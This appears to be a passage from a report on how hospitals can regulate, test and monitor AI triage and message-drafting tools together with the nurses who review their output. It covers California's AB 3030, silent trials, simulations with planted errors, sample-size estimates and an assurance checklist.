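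Two logs are helpful because the maker doesn't know how many people will be waiting at each desk. A control that works with three patients in the queue may fail with nine, and only the hospital can record that. The weakness of the standards is that they govern how risk is managed but set no minimum accuracy for the model or the nurse, so the quality of the result depends heavily on how sceptical the clinical safety officers are.

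NHS England's 2025 guidance covers "ambient scribes", a common kind of language-model product that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. NHS England expects buyers to follow both safety standards, and warns that a product that uses generative AI to summarise, rather than only transcribe, is likely to be a medical device. An intake tool similarly summarises a patient's typed answers, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that it is purely administrative. In the United States, by contrast, summary tools are the products most likely to be exempt.

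### California's rule for reviewed messages

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's health. The message must disclose the use of AI and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it. The law does not cover messages about appointments or billing.

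A draft reply does not need a notice if a registered nurse approves it. A telephone agent that discusses symptoms without human review must give the notice aloud at the start and end of the call. The law does not specify how long a review should take or require that the reviewer be able to see the patient's own message.

There are good reasons to exempt reviewed messages from the notice requirement. A nurse who reads and corrects a draft takes responsibility for it, much as a doctor does for a letter a secretary has typed. Notices on every message might make patients doubt sound advice or stop reading the notices. The exemption also encourages clinics to have a licensed person review messages they might otherwise send automatically.

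However, AB 3030 treats a careful review and a single click alike. It would not have required a notice on the faulty drafts that doctors in Biro and colleagues' study sent unedited, even though the patient might have been the only person left who could question the advice.

Which side is right depends partly on how patients respond to notices. If 100 of a clinic's drafts contain a serious error and reviewers catch a third of them, about 67 reach patients without a notice. If nobody reviews the drafts, all 100 reach patients with a notice. Review without a notice is safer unless the notice leads patients to question more than a third of the errors. That seems unlikely, since Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu found that warnings about ChatGPT's mistakes did not help even medical students.

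The clinic could also put the notice on messages that a nurse has reviewed, since AB 3030 doesn't prohibit this. If the notice led patients to question one in ten of the remaining errors, about 60 would go unchallenged instead of 67, but it would also cause some needless worry about correct messages. A legislature that wanted to keep the exemption could limit it to clinics that measure how many errors their reviewers catch, so that a reviewer's click alone would no longer qualify a message.

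## How to test a tool together with the nurses who will use it

None of the laws and standards described so far requires anyone to measure how many of a tool's errors nurses catch, but a hospital can make that measurement a condition of buying the tool. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) base rules for this measurement on their experiment with nursing students and an early-warning tool.

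### Three rules for testing

According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the paper's two minimum requirements are to evaluate people and AI together and to test across the whole range of AI performance, from strong to weak. The researchers add in AI Frontiers that patching the faults found in a test does not make a system safe, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. If a vendor fixes the three cases its tool failed, the hospital should repeat the test with cases the vendor has never seen.

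Testing the nurse and the tool separately does not predict how well they will do together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In one example, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. A hospital that compared the pair only with unaided staff would see a gain of 14 percentage points and miss that the pair did four points worse than the AI alone. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that AI tools sometimes improve clinicians' decisions and sometimes don't.

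A hospital has to define strong, mediocre and poor performance for triage before it can report them separately. A strong draft could give the right level, a mediocre draft could be off by one level for a patient who can safely wait, and a poor draft could rate an emergency as level 4 or 5. In this invented example, nurses working without the tool choose the right level for 80% of the patients in each group.

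| Quality of the draft | Patients | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 | 640 | 720 |
| Mediocre | 160 | 128 | 120 |
| Poor | 40 | 32 | 14 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80.0%) | 854 (85.4%) |

The average rises by more than five points, but nurses recognise 14 of the 40 emergencies in the "poor" row, down from 32. A vendor that published only the total could truthfully claim an improvement.

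*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review that predates the experiment with nursing students, calls the Ohio State group's work promising but "not yet definitive". The group also developed the testing method it recommends. But the invented example shows that the case for separate reporting doesn't depend on that method.

### Accuracy on past visits

The least expensive stage is to run the tool on the hospital's past visits and compare its draft triage levels with levels that experienced nurses have agreed on. The comparison measures the tool's error rate on its own for local patients and shows whether it interprets local abbreviations correctly. The records also contain the level a nurse chose without the tool, so the hospital can count the patients for whom both the nurse and the tool chose the wrong level.

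*A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, 2026) describes a sandbox, a test environment separate from the live record system. In it, a language model can sort past patient messages, flag urgent ones and draft replies. Each message took about five seconds and cost at most 4.4 US cents, so running the collection's 6,941 messages would take about ten hours and cost at most about $305. A hospital could afford to repeat the test for every new prompt.

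Gleason and colleagues tested the software rather than the model and give no accuracy figures. Their program for masking personal details also removed some medicine names, so the model may have received less complete messages than it would in real use. A hospital that masks its records should check what the masking removed before it blames the model for an omission.

### A silent trial

Past records can be more complete than the data a tool receives at the desk. A blood pressure entered ten minutes after triage looks in the record as if it had been available during triage. In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients but staff don't see its output. Running it live exposes missing, late or altered data.

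*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Its area under the curve was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 on live patients, no better than chance, and it flagged every kidney as blocked. The main cause was the file format. The researchers had trained the program on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. Converting them raised the area under the curve to 0.85, while adjusting for the new patients' younger age barely helped. A retrained version reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The program was not a language model, but an intake tool could fail in a similar way if the live system cut off a patient's complaint after 100 characters.

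*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials and no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported technical measures such as the area under the curve, but far fewer checked the output against the patients' actual clinical condition. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory. Until that guidance exists, a buyer should ask what the vendor compared the tool's hidden output with.

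Hiding the output creates an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent running complicates informed consent, since a tool may detect something that staff could have acted on. At Penda Health, for example, there were hidden alerts before a young adult's death. A partial solution is to send a case to a clinician away from the triage desk whenever the hidden draft is 1 or 2 and the nurse chose 4 or 5. Because this reveals the output for a few patients, the analysis should use the level that the nurse entered first.

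A chatbot that takes histories can't run silently, because patients have to answer it. They could talk to it after the nurse's usual intake, but by then they will have told their story once and will probably tell it better the second time.

### A simulation with planted errors

A silent trial cannot show whether nurses would catch the tool's errors. Testing this requires showing them wrong drafts, which should be done without real patients. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements* recommends simulation and interviews as one way to check safety requirements, particularly those about training and how people interact with machines. Its example is an infusion pump in intensive care.

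A triage test could use actors as patients at a desk and past messages in an inbox. The planted errors should be mistakes the tool made in the earlier stages, since invented ones may be too easy to spot. Each case needs one version with a correct draft, one with a wrong draft and one with no draft, and each nurse should see one of the three, chosen at random. The version with no draft shows how many emergencies nurses miss without the tool's help, and the version with a correct draft shows how often they reject good advice.

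The workload has to be realistic too. Nurses should have a queue, a ringing telephone and as little time per patient as they get on a busy shift. Most of the tool's drafts should be right, so that nurses don't expect an error each time.

### How many cases a simulation needs

Suppose nurses miss no emergencies in the simulation. If their true miss rate is p, the chance of this result in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/n. With 300 cases the limit is 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 cases.

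Cases that the same nurse reviews are not independent, since a careless nurse will tend to miss several. The usual correction multiplies the number of cases by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (cases per nurse − 1) × correlation within nurses

With 10 cases per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The hospital then needs about 570 cases and 57 nurses. Other assumptions give quite different totals.

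| Cases per nurse | Correlation | Design effect | Cases needed | Nurses needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 570 | 57 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1,110 | 111 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 420 | 84 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 870 | 44 |

This second step is an approximation. The design effect was derived for the precision of an average, not for an upper limit calculated from zero misses, and the correlation can't be estimated from a test without misses. The cases also have to differ, because if all 57 nurses review the same ten patients, the hospital learns little about any others.

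Which patients count as cases matters even more than the correlation. A test can support the claim that nurses miss fewer than 1% of emergencies with a wrong draft only if all 570 cases are emergencies with a wrong draft. If a vendor instead tests 300 ordinary patients, of whom 15 are emergencies, nurses could catch all 15 and their true miss rate for emergencies could still be as high as 18%.

Reviewing 100 drafts with ten planted errors among them, at two minutes a draft, would take each nurse three hours and 20 minutes, or 190 hours for all 57. A hospital can often stop sooner. If nurses miss 20 of the first 30 planted errors, about the rate among the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, the true miss rate is probably between 49% and 81%, and the hospital can reject the design without testing the other 540 planted errors.

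### A limited launch with a stopping rule

Nurses who know they are in a simulation may not behave as they would after three months of mostly sound drafts. A limited launch can reveal the habits nurses form over that time, along with workarounds and effects on real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) say in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* that even thorough pre-launch testing of how people use a tool will not reliably predict every problem in live use.

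Vasey and colleagues' guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers this stage. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, and 151 experts from 18 countries helped to choose them. Researchers should report, among other things, the tool's version, any changes during the study, how often users disagreed with the tool and why, errors and harm, and how users' performance changed with experience. A hospital can ask a vendor for a study reported this way. Vasey and colleagues warn, however, that following the guideline does not prove a study is good, and that studies at this stage are usually too small to show whether a tool works.

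York advises introducing AI gradually in low-risk areas. In triage, the tool could start with routine inbox messages, with a nurse still reading each original. But nurses would see few emergencies there, so months without an incident would not show how they handle one or justify moving the tool to the emergency desk.

Before launch, the hospital should write down a stopping rule that names who can switch the tool off. One serious harm to which a draft contributed should be enough for a pause. For other errors, the rule should set a number that triggers one. If a second nurse independently assesses 500 patients rated 4 or 5, and about 1% of such patients were seriously undertriaged before the tool arrived, the hospital would expect five cases and might pause at ten. That threshold would give a false alarm about 3% of the time. It would detect a tripling of the rate about 93% of the time but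 a doubling only about 54% of the time, so a count below ten is weak evidence that the rate hasn't changed. Checking the count every week would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms.

A hospital also has to decide who will tell the patient about an AI-related error and who will be accountable for it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after such errors, so the hospital has no tested approach to copy.

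Nursing researchers have mainly proposed ways to prepare staff. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) offers a seven-part guide for questioning AI recommendations at the bedside. When 31 professionals rated the relevance of its parts, the average score was 0.78, below the target of 0.90, and the researchers say the guide is not a validated decision rule. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 existing frameworks and guidance documents into a scheme that links nurses' knowledge of AI to governance, with indicators such as audits and completed safety checklists. Neither group tested whether nurses who use its framework catch more errors.

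### What to monitor after launch

The most important figure is how often nurses agreed with the tool in cases where it later proved wrong. The overall agreement rate is much less informative. To measure agreement with wrong drafts, the hospital needs a random sample of all drafts, including accepted ones, and an independent nurse who assesses each case from the patient's own words. If 5% of drafts are wrong, 1,000 audited drafts will contain about 50 errors. If nurses accepted 25 of those, the true acceptance rate for wrong drafts could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 63%. Sampling more drafts of level 4 and 5 would focus the audit where a missed error does the most harm.

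Review time is useful mainly for identifying summaries that a nurse could not have read in full, such as a 235-word summary reviewed in four seconds. A two-minute review may include time spent answering the telephone. The hospital should count edits to the urgency level or clinical facts separately from edits to style, because an edited draft can still contain the original error, as happened in Biro and colleagues' experiment.

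Following up patients rated low-acuity can reveal errors that neither the nurse nor the tool noticed. The hospital would look for return visits, admissions and deaths over the next few days, including those at other hospitals if it can get the data. These results arrive late and the worst outcomes are rare, so follow-up can't replace the audit.

Results by age, sex and language should be reported with the number of cases in each group. In the second silent trial by Kwong and colleagues, the program detected every blocked kidney in girls, with a published confidence interval of 100% to 100%. But there were only six such kidneys, so even if they were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as 39%. If 2% of patients use an interpreter, an audit of 1,000 drafts will include only about 20 from these patients, so the hospital will have to combine several audits or deliberately sample more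 of their drafts.

Whether nurses follow the review procedure is easier to measure. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a study of Romanian hospital nurses, found that 44 of 87 followed the procedure for an early-warning tool. The share was 70.3% among nurses with training in AI governance and 36.0% among the others. The trained nurses differed in other ways, such as how supported they felt by their organisation, so training may not explain the whole gap. A nurse who follows every step of the procedure can still accept a wrong draft.

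The hospital should re-test the tool on past visits, including some the vendor has not seen, after every update to the model, the prompt or the guidelines it retrieves. After a large change, it should also run a new simulation, even if the new version is more accurate, because nurses may check a better or more fluent tool less closely. The contract has to require the vendor to announce updates, or the hospital may not know about them.

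### Planting errors in live work

Audits find wrong drafts slowly. A hospital could speed this up by planting known errors among the drafts that nurses review during ordinary shifts, which would measure their attention when they don't know they are being tested. The serious ethical objection is that a nurse might accept a planted level 4 for a woman having a heart attack. The hospital would then have caused the harm it set out to prevent, to a patient who never agreed to take part.

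Software could reveal a planted error as soon as the nurse confirms it, before the triage level takes effect. That removes most of the danger, but the nurse has already begun to think of the patient as a minor case, and the correction itself might fail. Planting only errors that make patients look too urgent would be safer but would not measure undertriage.

Fictional patients avoid the worst of these problems. A hospital can add invented messages to a nurse's inbox, but at an emergency desk it would need an actor. If 20 nurses each received one invented message a week, the hospital would collect 1,040 results a year. At two minutes a message, that is about 35 hours of work. If results from the same nurse have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,040 results give only as much information as about 170 independent ones. Real patients would wait slightly longer, so the hospital should stop sending the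 messages when the queue is long. Nurses should know in advance that the hospital does this, and managers should not use the results to discipline anyone. Planting errors in real patients' cases is hard to justify when hospitals can answer much the same question with simulations and fictional messages.

### The cost of delay

In AI Frontiers, the Ohio State researchers concede that joint testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. During testing, patients depend on unaided triage, which missed about a third of critically ill patients in Sax and colleagues' study. If a tool prevented 12 missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, the low end of Ashour and El-Banna's projection, a six-month delay at a department with 50,000 visits a year would leave about 30 patients without a timely diagnosis.

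That calculation assumes the tool will reduce missed emergencies, which is what the test is meant to establish. Ashour and El-Banna's figures describe predictions, not what happens when nurses use them, and a tool that nurses trust too much could increase missed emergencies. Too little testing is also more common at present than too much. Alqaisi and colleagues cite a review of 93 studies of AI in nursing, of which only 7% tested the technology in real clinical settings.

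The objection is a good argument against requiring perfection. Suppose nurses miss 15% of emergencies on their own, 5% when the tool's draft is right and 20% when it is wrong. If 5% of drafts for emergencies are wrong, nurses using the tool miss under 6% overall. A hospital that insisted on a miss rate below 1% with wrong drafts would reject the tool and leave more patients at risk. The fair comparison is between the same nurses with and without the tool, provided the hospital also publishes the 20% miss rate with wrong drafts and tries to reduce it.

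Much of the testing need not cause long delays. Running past visits through the tool takes days, and nurses can do the simulation while the silent trial continues. The hardest part for one hospital is finding 57 nurses. The nine Shanghai departments that Jiang and colleagues surveyed had 196 eligible triage nurses, or about 22 each. Hospitals that plan to buy the same tool could share a simulation, then each run its own silent trial, since data feeds differ between hospitals.

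### An assurance checklist

The *Responsible AI Checklist* (2024) from CHAI, an American coalition on health AI, covers usefulness, fairness, safety, transparency, and privacy and security. Organisations fill it in mainly to review themselves. The list below covers only the tool and the nurse who confirms its output, and it requires evidence that an outsider could check.

| Item | Evidence needed | Not enough alone |
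|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Written list of the patients, staff and decisions the tool covers | "Supports clinicians" |
| Local accuracy | Undertriage and overtriage on the hospital's past visits, against levels agreed by experienced nurses | Results from another hospital |
| Shared errors | Number of patients whom nurse and tool both got wrong | Separate accuracy figures |
| Live data | Silent-trial results, checked against clinical findings | Area under the curve |
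| Errors caught | Planted errors caught and missed under realistic workload, with numbers of nurses and different cases | Average accuracy with the tool |
| Good advice rejected | Share of right drafts that nurses overrode in the same simulation | Survey of trust |
| Patient's own words | Demonstration that nurses can see them beside the summary | Summary marked "reviewed" |
| Authority to override | Written policy, and recent overrides with what followed | Statement that nurses decide |
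| Limited launch | DECIDE-AI report, stopping rule and name of the person who can switch the tool off | Absence of complaints |
| Monitoring | Random audit of accepted drafts, and follow-up of patients rated 4 or 5 | Agreement rate |
| Patient groups | Errors and numbers of patients by age, sex and language | Percentages without numbers |
| Updates | Contract clause requiring notice, and re-test results for each version | Vendor's release notes |
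| Response to harm | Named person who informs the patient, and a record of the draft, the patient's words and the nurse's decision | Incident form |
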